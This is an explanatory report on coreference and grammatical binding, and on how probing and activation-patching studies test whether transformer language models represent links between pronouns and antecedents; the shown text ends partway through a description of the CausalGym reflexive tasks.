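# Coreference and binding inside language models: what probing and patching show

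## What do coreference and binding mean, in a sentence and in a language model?

A mention is any word or phrase that refers to someone or something. Coreference is the relation between two mentions of the same person or thing. "The nurse told the king that she had hurt herself" contains four mentions of people. On the usual reading, "the nurse", "she" and "herself" refer to one person and "the king" refers to another. A pronoun's antecedent is the mention it takes its reference from. Pronouns such as "herself" and "themselves" are called reflexives.

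A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Such models can often answer a question like "Who got hurt?", so something inside them must make these links. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of neural networks, look for it in two ways. In probing, they train a small classifier to read a property, such as which person a pronoun refers to, from the numbers that a model computes. In patching, they replace some of those numbers and measure how the model's answer changes. Both methods require researchers to specify the relation they are looking for, and the everyday description of a pronoun as "referring back" covers different relations that linguists distinguish.

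### Coreference, bound variables and attributes

A simple example of coreference is "Anna left. She was tired," where "Anna" and "she" refer to the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora* treats such pronouns as unproblematic because they take their referent from their antecedent.

"Every boy thinks he won" looks similar, but "every boy" names no one in particular, so it gives "he" no person to refer to. The sentence means that, for each boy x, x thinks that x won, with "he" as the last x. Linguists call this bound-variable anaphora. Unlike coreference, it does not work across sentences. "Every professor came to the party. He had a great time" is odd unless "he" is some man already under discussion, but it is unremarkable with a name in place of "every professor". Some pronouns are neither coreferential nor bound variables. In "Few professors came to the party. They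 had a good time", treating "they" as a variable would give the meaning that few professors both came and had a good time, which could be true even if many professors came and were bored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that "few professors" does not refer to a group, so "they" cannot corefer with it.

A name can bind a pronoun or corefer with it. Grodzinsky and Reinhart (1993), in *The Innateness of Binding and Coreference*, use the sentence "Alfred thinks he is a great cook, and Felix does too". If "he" is a bound variable, Alfred and Felix each think that they themselves are great cooks. If "he" corefers with "Alfred", both think that Alfred is a great cook. The first half of the sentence alone is true in the same circumstances on either reading, so no question about that half could reveal which reading a person or a model has computed.

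The third relation links two different things, such as a person and an object. In "Anna has the map, Tom has the key", no mention corefers with any other, but a reader has to remember who has which object to answer "Who has the key?". Interpretability researchers call this relation binding, and one proposal is that a model puts a shared label, a binding ID, on both members of a pair. Answering "What does she have?" about the same sentence requires linking "she" to Anna, which is coreference, and then Anna to the map, which is binding.

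Linguists and interpretability researchers use "binding" differently, so this report uses two longer terms. In *grammatical binding*, the linguist's sense, an antecedent fixes the reference of a pronoun or reflexive under conditions set by sentence structure. (Linguists distinguish this from the binding of variables by logical operators, as Fischer (2011) explains in *Theories of Binding*.) *Entity-attribute binding*, the interpretability researcher's sense, means keeping track of which attribute in a text belongs to which entity. A model could do one perfectly and the other poorly. The online notes *C-Command & Binding Domains* describe the interpretability sense as a pointer from the place where information is needed back to its source, and the linguistic sense as narrower.

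### C-command and the binding principles

The structural condition on grammatical binding is a relation between positions in a tree. Linguists draw a sentence as phrases inside phrases, and brackets can stand in for the drawing (S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase, PP a prepositional phrase):

    [S [NP Anna] [VP recognized [NP herself]]]

S splits into two parts, "Anna" and "recognized herself", which are sisters. A phrase c-commands its sister and everything inside its sister, so "Anna" c-commands "herself". But "herself" does not c-command "Anna", because the sister of "herself" is the verb "recognized", which does not contain "Anna".

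The formal definition gives the same result. According to *Binding Theory* (Asudeh and Dalrymple, 2006), A c-commands B if A does not dominate (contain) B and the first branching node above A does. One phrase binds another, in the grammatical sense, when it c-commands the other and the two share an index, the subscript linguists use to mark an intended link.

The value of the definition shows in a sentence with two candidates:

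    [S [NP the brother [PP of [NP the queen]]] [VP hurt [NP himself]]]

"The queen" is the noun nearest to "himself", with only the verb in between. The first branching node above "the queen" is the phrase "of the queen", which does not contain "himself". The first branching node above the whole phrase "the brother of the queen" is S, which does contain "himself". So the antecedent is the brother, not the queen.

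Gender alone would also pick out the brother here, so the sentence is a poor test on its own. If we replace the queen with a king, both nouns match "himself", but the injured man is still the brother. "The king" is then a distractor, a noun that could be mistaken for the antecedent but is not in the right structural position. *Pronominal Anaphora* (Fischer, 2010) gives the opposite case, "Anna's brother recognized herself". Only "Anna" has the right gender, but the sentence is ungrammatical because "Anna" is inside the subject and does not c-command the reflexive.

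Noam Chomsky's *Lectures on Government and Binding* (1981) stated three principles on this basis. The example sentences in the table come from Asudeh and Dalrymple.

| Principle | Condition | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A reflexive, or a reciprocal such as "each other", needs a binder inside its local domain | "Bill said that Gonzo voted for himself", where "himself" is Gonzo | The same sentence, where "himself" is Bill |
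| B | Any other pronoun must have no binder inside its local domain | "Bill said that Gonzo voted for him", where "him" is Bill | The same sentence, where "him" is Gonzo |
| C | A name or description must have no binder anywhere | "When he voted for George, Gonzo was drunk", where "he" is Gonzo | "He said that Gonzo voted for Bill", where "he" is Bill |

In simple cases, the local domain is the smallest clause around the pronoun. In the first two rows that is "Gonzo voted for himself" or "Gonzo voted for him", and Bill is outside it. Branco (2021), in *Anaphoric Binding*, describes the local domain as the phrases that the pronoun's own verb selects. "Voted" selects Gonzo and the pronoun, while "said" selects Bill. The sentence about the nurse and the king also has two clauses, and the local domain of "herself" is "she had hurt herself". Its binder is "she", so "herself" refers to the nurse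 only because "she" does. The grammar requires "herself" to refer to the same person as "she", but it does not require that person to be the nurse. In a story with another woman in it, both words could refer to that woman instead.

The binding domain is sometimes smaller than a clause. "We heard some stories about each other" is grammatical and "We heard John's stories about each other" is not, although both are single clauses. Chomsky's revised definition, which Fischer sets out step by step, therefore makes the domain the smallest phrase that contains the pronoun, the word that governs it, and a subject. "John's" counts as a subject inside the noun phrase, so the domain is "John's stories about each other", where "each other" has no binder. The principles still wrongly predict that reflexives and plain pronouns never appear in the same position with the same meaning. "Max glanced behind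 himself" and "Max glanced behind him" can both mean that Max looked over his own shoulder. The domain also varies between languages. In Icelandic, Branco reports, which antecedents a reflexive can take depends on whether the verb of its clause is indicative or subjunctive.

The binding principles can leave more than one possible antecedent. In "Claire described Joan to herself", "herself" can refer to either woman. Branco therefore separates filters, which remove impossible antecedents, from preferences, which choose among those that remain. A model that favors Claire over Joan in this sentence is showing a preference that the binding principles allow.

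Word order might seem a cheaper way to state all this. Coopmans and Martin, in *Diverging views on the role of structured representations*, use four sentences to argue that it fails for Principle C:

- "When the boy finished his essay, he was happy."
- "When he finished his essay, the boy was happy."
- "The boy was happy when he finished his essay."
- "He was happy when the boy finished his essay."

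"He" can refer to the boy in every sentence except the last. The pronoun also comes before "the boy" in the second sentence, so a ban on pronouns that precede their antecedents would wrongly rule out that reading. The difference is that "he" is the subject of the whole last sentence and c-commands "the boy", while in the second sentence it is inside the "when" clause and c-commands nothing outside it. Reinhart (1976), in *The Syntactic Domain of Anaphora*, argued that restrictions on anaphora depend on the first branching node, and that the older relation "precede-and-command", which combined order with structure, plays no role. Some later theories keep the idea of a dominant position but define it by grammatical functions, such as subject and object, rather than by trees.

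It is less clear how much of coreference these principles govern. In "Most of her friends adore Lucie", "her" can be Lucie, though "Lucie" does not c-command "her". If "every actress" replaces "Lucie", the corresponding reading disappears. Grodzinsky and Reinhart conclude from such pairs that c-command is a condition on bound variables, and that speakers compute coreference by a separate procedure. They also draw on studies in which children, shown a picture of Oscar touching himself, accepted "Oscar touches him" about half the time, as if guessing. But with "Every boy touches him", children rejected the forbidden reading about as reliably as they obeyed Principle A. Jane Grimshaw and Sara Rosen had interpreted such data differently in 1990. They argued that children know the rule but sometimes fail to obey it, since children accept the correct picture close to 100% of the time, which would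 be strange if they did not know the rule.

On either account, an ordinary pronoun can corefer with a name without any particular tree relation between them, so a model's success on such pairs is weak evidence that it is sensitive to c-command. Reflexives in object position and pronouns with antecedents like "every boy" are better tests.

### Where a transformer could hold the link

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. A token's activation at a given layer is the vector the model computes there. At the position of "she", for example, the stream might at first encode little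 more than the word itself, and by the last layer encode much about the person, the clause and the likely next word.

One part of each layer transforms the vector at each position separately. The other part consists of attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. A model must therefore use attention to link two mentions at different places in a text.

A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position i is compared with the key at each available position j by a dot product, which gives a score

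    sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by taking exponentials and dividing by their total, and uses these weights to average the values. A final matrix maps the average back into the residual stream at position i. The query and key thus determine where the head copies from, and the value determines what it copies.

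For example, a simplified head might use vectors of two numbers. The first number represents likely gender (1 for female, -1 for male), and the second represents being the subject of the main clause (1 for yes, 0 for no). The query at "she" is (1, 1), the key at "nurse" is (1, 1), and the key at "king" is (-1, 0). Without the division by √d, the scores are 2 for "nurse" and -1 for "king". If these were the only two positions, the weights would be about 95% and 5%, so the head would copy mostly from "nurse". Real heads have longer vectors, whose entries seldom have such clear meanings.

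An attention head's calculation has no terms for sisters or branching nodes. It compares pairs of vectors, so c-command can affect the attention weights only if earlier layers have written the relevant tree information into those vectors. They may well do so, since the architecture does not prevent it. But a head that selects the subject of the clause, or simply the first person mentioned, would also produce the right antecedent for many sentences.

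Every attention head in a left-to-right model uses causal masking, which sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so position i receives information only from itself and earlier positions. This lets the model learn to predict each next token without having seen it. It also means that the activation at a word cannot depend on the words after it. In "When he finished his essay, the boy was happy", the vector at "he" is the same whether the sentence continues with "the boy", "the teacher" or "it started to rain". It may encode a prediction that a man or boy will be mentioned, but the link to this boy can exist only at "the boy" or later. Likewise, in "Anna left. She was tired", the vector at "Anna" is unaffected by "She". So if a probe finds coreference in a vector taken from the earlier of two mentions, it has detected either a prediction about the continuation or some property that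 tends to go with coreference. Models such as BERT do not have this limit because their heads attend in both directions, so results from them do not carry over on this point.

A model's output gives only indirect evidence about the link between a pronoun and its antecedent. Davis (2022), in *Incremental Processing of Principle B*, measured how the probability that four models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3, assigned to "him" changed with the gender of an earlier name. In sentences like "Mike thought Kevin hated him", where Principle B prevents "him" from referring to Kevin, a male embedded subject made "him" less probable than a female one did. The male name made "him" more probable in sentences like "The book about Fred worried him", where "him" may be Fred. Distance cannot explain the reversal, since Kevin and Fred are each the noun nearest to "him", and Davis infers that the models had learned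 some aspects of Principle B. The inference is reasonable, but every complex subject consisted of an inanimate noun followed by "about" and a name, so a model that had only learned to treat nouns after "about" differently would show the same pattern. As Davis concedes, such probabilities also cannot establish that a model interprets "him" as any particular person.

Coopmans and Martin are more sceptical. All four of their sentences about the boy and his essay are grammatical but differ in what they can mean, so training on next-word prediction may do little to teach a model the difference. This argument is reasonable for single sentences but weaker for whole texts, because the text after "He was happy when the boy finished his essay" will usually continue to treat "he" and the boy as different people, and a model has to predict that text too.

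Another difficulty is that the cues tend to coincide in English. In "Anna recognized herself", Anna is the first person mentioned, the nearest noun, the subject, and the phrase that c-commands the reflexive. "The brother of the king hurt himself" separates c-command from nearness, and "Gonzo's friend voted for himself" separates it from order of mention, since Gonzo comes first but the friend is the antecedent. C-command is harder to separate from subjecthood, because the subject of an English clause normally c-commands the object.

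This raises two questions about language models. First, does a model store the link between a pronoun and its antecedent, and if so, in which activations and attention heads, or does it recompute the link each time a later word depends on it? Second, does forming or storing the link require the sentence's syntactic tree, or are order of mention, grammatical role and the identity of the words enough?

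## Can a link between two mentions be read from a model's activations and attention?

If a model stores the link between "the nurse" and "she", researchers should be able to recover it from the activations at those words. They test this by training a classifier, or probe, to predict from the activations of two mentions whether they refer to the same entity. They can also check, without a classifier, which earlier word each attention head weights most. Both methods had some success on models from 2018 and 2019, but a successful probe does not show that the model itself uses the link.

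### Probing pairs of mentions

The standard version is edge probing, which Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, introduced for coreference and seven other tasks. For a pair such as "the nurse" and "she", it works as follows:

1. Run the text through the model, keeping the model's weights fixed, and collect the vectors at the tokens of each mention.
2. Combine the vectors inside each mention into a single vector.
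3. Join the two resulting vectors end to end and feed them to a small neural network, which outputs a number between 0 and 1.
4. Train the probe on pairs that human annotators have labelled, and test it on new pairs.

In symbols, with hₖ for the model's vector at token k of a mention:

    r = Σₖ aₖ W hₖ
    P(same entity) = σ(f([r₁ ; r₂]))

The matrix W and the weights aₖ are learned, and the weights sum to one within each mention. The function f is a two-layer network, and σ maps the output of f to the range from 0 to 1. The calculation uses only vectors from the two mentions, so any information the probe uses about the verb, the clause or the other people in the sentence must already be present in the vectors at "the nurse" and "she".

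Most of the pairs came from OntoNotes, a large collection of texts annotated by experts. The annotators marked only the mentions that corefer, so Tenney and colleagues counted every other pair as a negative example. They also used a set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which grammar permits two antecedents and the reader must choose by meaning. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they" refers to the characters.

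The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of real links that the probe finds. "Words alone" means the same probe trained on vectors that represent each word without its context. ELMo is a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, and GPT is an early left-to-right transformer.

| Model | OntoNotes, words alone | OntoNotes, in context | Winograd, words alone | Winograd, in context |
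|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 75.3 | 84.0 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| GPT | 71.8 | 86.3 | 51.7 | 53.8 |
| BERT-base | 74.9 | 90.2 | 54.3 | 54.9 |
| BERT-large | 75.7 | 91.4 | 53.0 | 61.4 |

Word identity is often enough to identify coreference on OntoNotes, since two mentions of "Disney" in one text usually refer to the same company. Context adds about 15 points for the three transformers. On the Winograd sentences it adds almost nothing, except in BERT-large, where the gain is uncertain because individual runs scored either in the mid-50s or in the high 60s. The probes thus recovered coreference mostly where names, gender or grammar could determine it.

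GPT's score also shows that this kind of probe works despite causal masking. In GPT, the evidence for the link must come from the vector at the later mention, "she", or from the probe's comparison of the two vectors.

### Where in the model the information appears

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked how many layers of BERT a probe needs. They trained a series of probes, the first on word vectors only, the second on those plus layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain from each layer, and the average layer at which the gains arrive, are

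    Δ(ℓ) = F1(ℓ) − F1(ℓ−1)
    expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If the score rose by 10 points at layer 1, by 5 at layer 4 and nowhere else, the expected layer would be (1·10 + 4·5)/15 = 2. By this measure, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. Older language-processing software ran these steps in the same order.

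The probe's predictions for single sentences are more informative. In "he saw the hurt man, but he went around him", the probe needed only word vectors to link "him" with "the hurt man" and the first "he" with the second. It needed several more layers to stop linking mentions of different people. In "he would not stop to help him either", the probe identified "to help him" as a purpose in layers 5 to 7 and separated "him" from "he" at layer 8. Principle B forbids linking "him" with "he" here, because the understood subject of "help" is "he". This order is consistent with a model that works out the structure first and the reference afterwards. But one sentence is not enough to show that the model uses the earlier step in the later one, and a crude rule that treats "he" and "him" as different people when they are close together would give the same answer.

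The order of the tasks also depends on the test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the measurement on the 12-layer BERT-base, grouping examples by the number of tokens the probe had to span. The expected layer for coreference rose as they included pairs that were further apart. Coreferent mentions tend to be far apart, so distance may partly explain why coreference comes late in the order. By varying the mix of short and long examples, Slobodkin and colleagues could put seven tasks into 196 different orders. In one comparison, dependencies came earlier than named entities at every distance, but later overall when the test contained long dependencies and short names.

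In a left-to-right model, what a probe can detect depends on the token position as well as the layer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed for the contents of boxes in texts where those contents change, which tests entity-attribute binding rather than coreference. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes found no consistent record of all the boxes at once. Further probes suggested that the model assembles information about a box only after the phrase that queries it. If coreference works similarly, a probe at the pronoun could miss a link that the model computes later, when a question or a verb requires it. However, the study's accuracy measure can overstate the probes' performance, because a probe that predicts "not present" for every object can still score well.

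### Reading the antecedent from attention

Attention weights offer a more direct test, because they determine which positions a head copies from. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used each of the 144 attention heads in BERT-base as a classifier without training it further. They took the main word of each mention ("brother" in "the brother of the queen") and found the other word the head gave the most weight. They counted the head as correct if that word was the main word of one of the mention's antecedents.

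The test used the version of OntoNotes prepared for the CoNLL-2012 competition, with documents cut to 128 tokens. The best head was head 4 in layer 5. Clark and colleagues compared it with three simple methods, and the table gives the percentage of mentions for which each chose a correct antecedent.

| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
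| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Best attention head | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

Although no one trained the attention head to link mentions, it does far more than pick the nearest one. On ordinary nouns, it scores 18 points higher than word matching, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match near-synonyms.

But the rule-based system does better still with simple rules. It looks for a mention with exactly the same words, then one with the same main word, then one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any mention. At each step it picks the nearest match. None of the rules uses c-command or any other tree relation between the two mentions. An accuracy of 65% on this corpus is therefore no evidence that the attention head is sensitive to sentence structure.

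The scoring was also generous in two ways. Every mention tested had an antecedent, so the head was never tested on whether it would leave a mention of someone new unlinked. Clark and colleagues also ignored attention to the markers that BERT places at the start and end of a text, so a head with most of its weight on a marker could still count as correct if the rest favored the antecedent. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to the end marker, apparently as a way of doing nothing. Clark and colleagues report, however, that ignoring the markers made little difference for most heads.

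Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, tried the same approach on bridging anaphora, in which a later mention depends on an earlier one without referring to the same thing. For example, after a mention of Poland, "the economy" means the economy of Poland. They used 622 examples from the ISNotes corpus and measured the attention between the main words of the two mentions, relative to the attention paid to the rest of the input. A few BERT heads gave consistently high values, including one in layer 5, one in layer 9 and several in the last two layers. None of them was the coreference head that Clark and colleagues had found. The signal was weaker with more sentences between the mentions.

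Pairs such as "house" and "basement" or "disease" and "infection" were easy. Pairs that depended on the particular text were hard, such as a company named Delmed and the "chief executive" who resigned from it. This pattern would be expected if the heads respond mainly to words with related meanings, and Pandit and Hou did not compare attention to the antecedent with attention to related nouns that were not antecedents. They also had whole models fill the gap in phrases like "the economy of ___". The best version chose the right antecedent 28.05% of the time, against 50.08% for the best specialized system at the time.

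### What the annotators count as coreference

A probe's score measures agreement with annotators, who follow different definitions of coreference in different corpora. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) compares the annotation guidelines of several corpora, including OntoNotes and PreCo, a corpus of English comprehension exams. PreCo links "he" and "the teacher" in "he is the teacher", but OntoNotes does not. OntoNotes can link a verb such as "grow" to a later noun phrase that refers to the same event, but PreCo never annotates verbs.

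Generic nouns cause similar trouble. One PreCo text says that melting permafrost can destroy trees, and that when holes form in the ground, "trees fall into them and die". PreCo's annotators treat the two mentions of trees as coreferent. OntoNotes usually does not mark such pairs, and a coreference system trained on it did not link these two mentions.

This matters for edge probing because Tenney and colleagues used every unmarked OntoNotes pair as a negative example. A probe trained on those labels would learn to classify the two mentions of trees as not coreferent, even if the model's activations represented them as the same. So the probe partly learns the annotators' policy. Testing it on a second corpus helps only if the researchers separate the disputed types of mention from the rest, as Porada does for coreference systems.

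The choice of test can reverse the result. The 2019 probes did well on OntoNotes but scored close to chance on Winograd sentences. Porada found that large models, when asked directly, did better than other systems on Winograd sentences but worse on some ordinary pronouns in OntoNotes and similar corpora. One explanation he considers is that the right answer to a Winograd sentence is the noun that could best replace the pronoun, which is close to the prediction task the models trained on. Some models' training data may also have included Winograd test items, but the pattern held on datasets where this is unlikely.

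### Has the probe found the link or computed it?

A classifier with enough capacity can learn a task by itself from very little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a task with no linguistic content. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity:

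    selectivity = accuracy(real task) − accuracy(control task)

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.3% of words correctly, but it also reached 92.8% on the control task's random tags. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. For dependencies, where the task is to find the word on which each word depends, the control assigned each word type one fixed target, which was the word itself, the first word or the last word. The probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on this control (93.0%) than on the real dependencies (92.3%).

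Hewitt and Liang did not test coreference, but edge probing uses the same kind of multilayer network, so the worry still applies. The words-alone baseline partly addresses it. This baseline uses the same type of classifier and the same training pairs, so its 75.7 on OntoNotes already includes what the probe can memorize about words. The gain to 91.4 must come from what BERT-large adds in context. But not all such gains come from training. When Tenney and colleagues gave ELMo random weights above the word level, the probes still beat the words-alone baseline, although the trained weights accounted for over 70% of the improvement across tasks.

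*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of control tasks. A control task always gives "love" the same tag, although in English it can be a noun or a verb, so the best control probe only memorizes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which reflects the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Control tasks are still a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy.

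A recent control accounts for position, an obvious confound for coreference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early activations succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by decoding position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. A coreference study could shuffle labels among pairs of mentions with the same order and distance, which would show whether a probe had decoded more than "the first person mentioned" or "the nearest noun".

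Even a probe that passes these controls may have decoded something the model never uses. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) demonstrated this with arithmetic, where the correct calculation is known. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute the remainder when a² + b is divided by 113. This calculation requires a² and b, but not b². Linear and nonlinear probes nevertheless decoded b² with 100% accuracy, because the activations identify b and the probe can work out b² from it.

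Their alternative, circuit probing, searches for a subset of the model's own weights whose output groups inputs by the variable being tested. A very simple classifier, given one example of each value, then tests the grouping. For b² it reached 54.9%, where chance is 50%. Chance is 50% because two numbers share each square. For example, 5² and 108² both leave a remainder of 25. If the outputs identified only b, the classifier would recognize the number it had been given as an example and miss the other. A separate analysis, which intervened on the activations, confirmed that b² played no part in the model's answers. Later in the same paper, Lepori and colleagues apply circuit probing to reflexives in GPT-2.

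Trying to erase b² from the activations lowered the model's accuracy. This drop was misleading as evidence that the model needed b², because the erasure had also damaged the information about b.

Coreference probes are open to the same error. Suppose the vectors at "nurse", "she" and "king" each encode a likely gender. A pair probe can learn that mentions with matching genders usually refer to the same person, and so link "she" to "nurse" even if the model itself has not linked them. To test whether the model has, researchers need to change the activations to alter the supposed link while keeping gender, position and word identity fixed, then check whether the model's answer changes.

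## How does patching show that a model uses the link?

In activation patching, researchers replace one of a model's activations with the corresponding one from another prompt. If the answer changes, the activation affects the output, but this does not show what the activation contains. A patched vector that changes the output from "himself" to "themselves" may encode a link to a particular noun, or only the fact that something in the sentence was plural.

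### A single replacement

Researchers begin with a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt, which differ in one respect and lead to different answers. The rest is mechanical:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store (cache) its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one. The model computes everything after that point from the replacement.
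4. Compare the new answer with the answers from the first two runs.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with an example. If replacing one activation with its counterpart from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", then that activation matters for recalling where a landmark is.

For reflexives, the clean prompt might be "The kings near the nurse hurt" and the corrupted prompt "The king near the nurse hurt". The model predicts the reflexive at "hurt". A convenient score is logit("themselves") minus logit("himself"), where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word. With invented numbers, suppose the score is +3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and +2.5 after patching. Then

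    recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
             = (2.5 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2))
             = 0.9

A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean score completely.

The significance of a recovery of 0.9 depends on where the patch was made. Before the first layer, the vector at the noun encodes little more than the word itself. Replacing the vector for "king" with the one for "kings" at that point is equivalent to editing the prompt, so recovery has to be 1. Patching the noun a few layers later mostly confirms that its number affects the reflexive. Neither result is evidence of a link between the noun and the reflexive.

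A patch at "hurt" tells us more, because it shows that the information has reached the position where the model predicts the reflexive. But the vector there could contain a bare "plural", or it could contain a pointer to a noun. Two prompts with different structures can separate these possibilities. Suppose we take the activation at "hurt" in "Near the queen the king hurt" and insert it at "hurt" in "The kings near the queen hurt":

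| What the activation carries | Expected reflexive after the patch |
|---|---|
| Number and gender of the antecedent | himself |
| "The antecedent is the second noun" | herself |
| "The antecedent is the subject" | themselves |

"Herself" would be the most striking result, since neither prompt on its own leads to it. The model would produce "themselves" even if the patch did nothing, so it would be the weakest evidence.

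Makelov and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with names. GPT-2 Small usually completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They patched activations between such sentences and versions with the first two names swapped ("John and Mary went to the store"), where the right answer is still "Mary". If a patch makes the model answer "John", the activation must have supplied information about a name's position rather than the answer itself. Replacing the whole residual stream vector at the last word, after layer 8 of the model's 12 (counting from zero), produced the wrong name in 54.8% of cases. This is much closer to evidence of a link than a result about a noun's number is, although the link here is to a place in the order of mention.

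### Tracing the route

An ordinary patch also changes every later component that depends on the patched one. Researchers use path patching to find out which components feed into which. They replace the output of one component, hold the other components at their original values, and let the change reach only a chosen receiver, such as a later attention head or the model's output. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) uses ordinary patching to measure a component's indirect effect and path patching to measure its direct effect. Its prompts include "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and the same sentence with "bike" in place of "sister", which makes "them" a less likely continuation. All prompts have the same length, so their positions correspond.

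Attention knockout tests whether information travels directly from one word to another. Researchers set the attention score sᵢⱼ to minus infinity, which makes the weight from position i to position j zero, either in one head or in all heads across several layers. If the model stops preferring "themselves" when the position of "hurt" cannot attend to "kings", information was travelling along that connection.

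A missing effect is harder to interpret, because the information may travel through another word. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) found such indirect routes in Pythia-1b, an openly available model. In sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any", the word "any" depends on the "No" at the start. The information about negation appeared at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in later ones. Blocking attention from "landed" to "No" might therefore change little, even though the model uses the information.

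Researchers call the set of components and connections they identify a circuit. They then test its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behavior it reproduces without the rest of the model. One method is to keep the circuit's activations from the clean prompt, replace all others with activations from the corrupted prompt, and compute recovery as before. A high score shows that the circuit is sufficient on those prompts, but not that every part is necessary, since the whole model would score 1. Researchers therefore also remove all or part of the circuit and check whether the behavior disappears.

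### Finding the direction that carries a variable

Replacing the whole vector at "kings" transfers the word's number, gender and meaning together. To transfer only one of these, researchers need to know which part of the vector encodes it. Many work from the hypothesis that a model encodes a variable along a direction, or in a small subspace, rather than in individual entries of the vector.

The usual framework is the interchange intervention, which replaces activations as in activation patching but compares the result with an explicit hypothesis about the model's algorithm. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple procedure, such as "find whether the subject is singular or plural, then choose the reflexive that matches it". The model then runs on a base prompt, with some of its activations replaced by those from a source prompt. The researcher uses the procedure to work out what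 the answer should be if only the subject's number came from the source prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the patched model gives that answer.

For a single direction a of length 1, with h(b) and h(s) for the activations on the base and source prompts, the patched activation is

    h* = h(b) + (a·h(s) − a·h(b)) a

The dot products measure how far each activation extends along a. The formula changes the base activation's component along a to match the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged.

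Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds the direction by training. The model's weights stay fixed, and an optimizer adjusts a to make the answer y* that the hypothesis predicts as probable as possible after the patch:

    minimize over a:  − Σ log P(y* | base b, patched from source s)

The sum runs over training pairs. For a larger subspace, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates. Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates to swap, so the researcher does not have to guess the size of the subspace.

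Lepori and colleagues object that this framework requires a complete hypothesis about how the input leads to the answer, which nobody has for ordinary language modeling. The framework works best when the rival algorithms are explicit. In another of their experiments with remainders, a small transformer learned to compute a² − b². It could have squared both numbers and subtracted, or multiplied a + b by a − b, since both give the same answer. Boundless DAS strongly supported squaring, as did their own method, circuit probing. Similarly, a rule that uses c-command and a rule that uses the first noun agree on most English sentences. But a language model may combine several cues, in which case neither rule would fully describe what it does.

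### CausalGym and reflexives

Arora and colleagues built the benchmark CausalGym to compare methods for finding such directions. It has 29 tasks, 28 of which they adapted from SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests for language models. The tasks cover agreement, words such as "any" that need a negative context, sentences that invite a wrong first parse, and dependencies between distant words. Three involve reflexives:

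- "The farmer/farmers behind the actors embarrassed himself/themselves"
- "The farmer/farmers that loved the actors embarrassed himself/themselves"
- "The farmer/farmers that the actors loved embarrassed himself/themselves"

Only the subject's grammatical number changes within a pair. The distractor, "actors", stays the same, and the past-tense verb has the same form for singular and plural subjects.

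Each of the seven methods supplies one direction for the patching formula. Besides DAS, they include the weight vector of a linear probe and the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts that difference for how the activations vary within each class. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering look for the main variation in the activations without using the labels, and a random direction serves as a baseline. The methods that need training used 400 examples per task, and testing used a separate 100.

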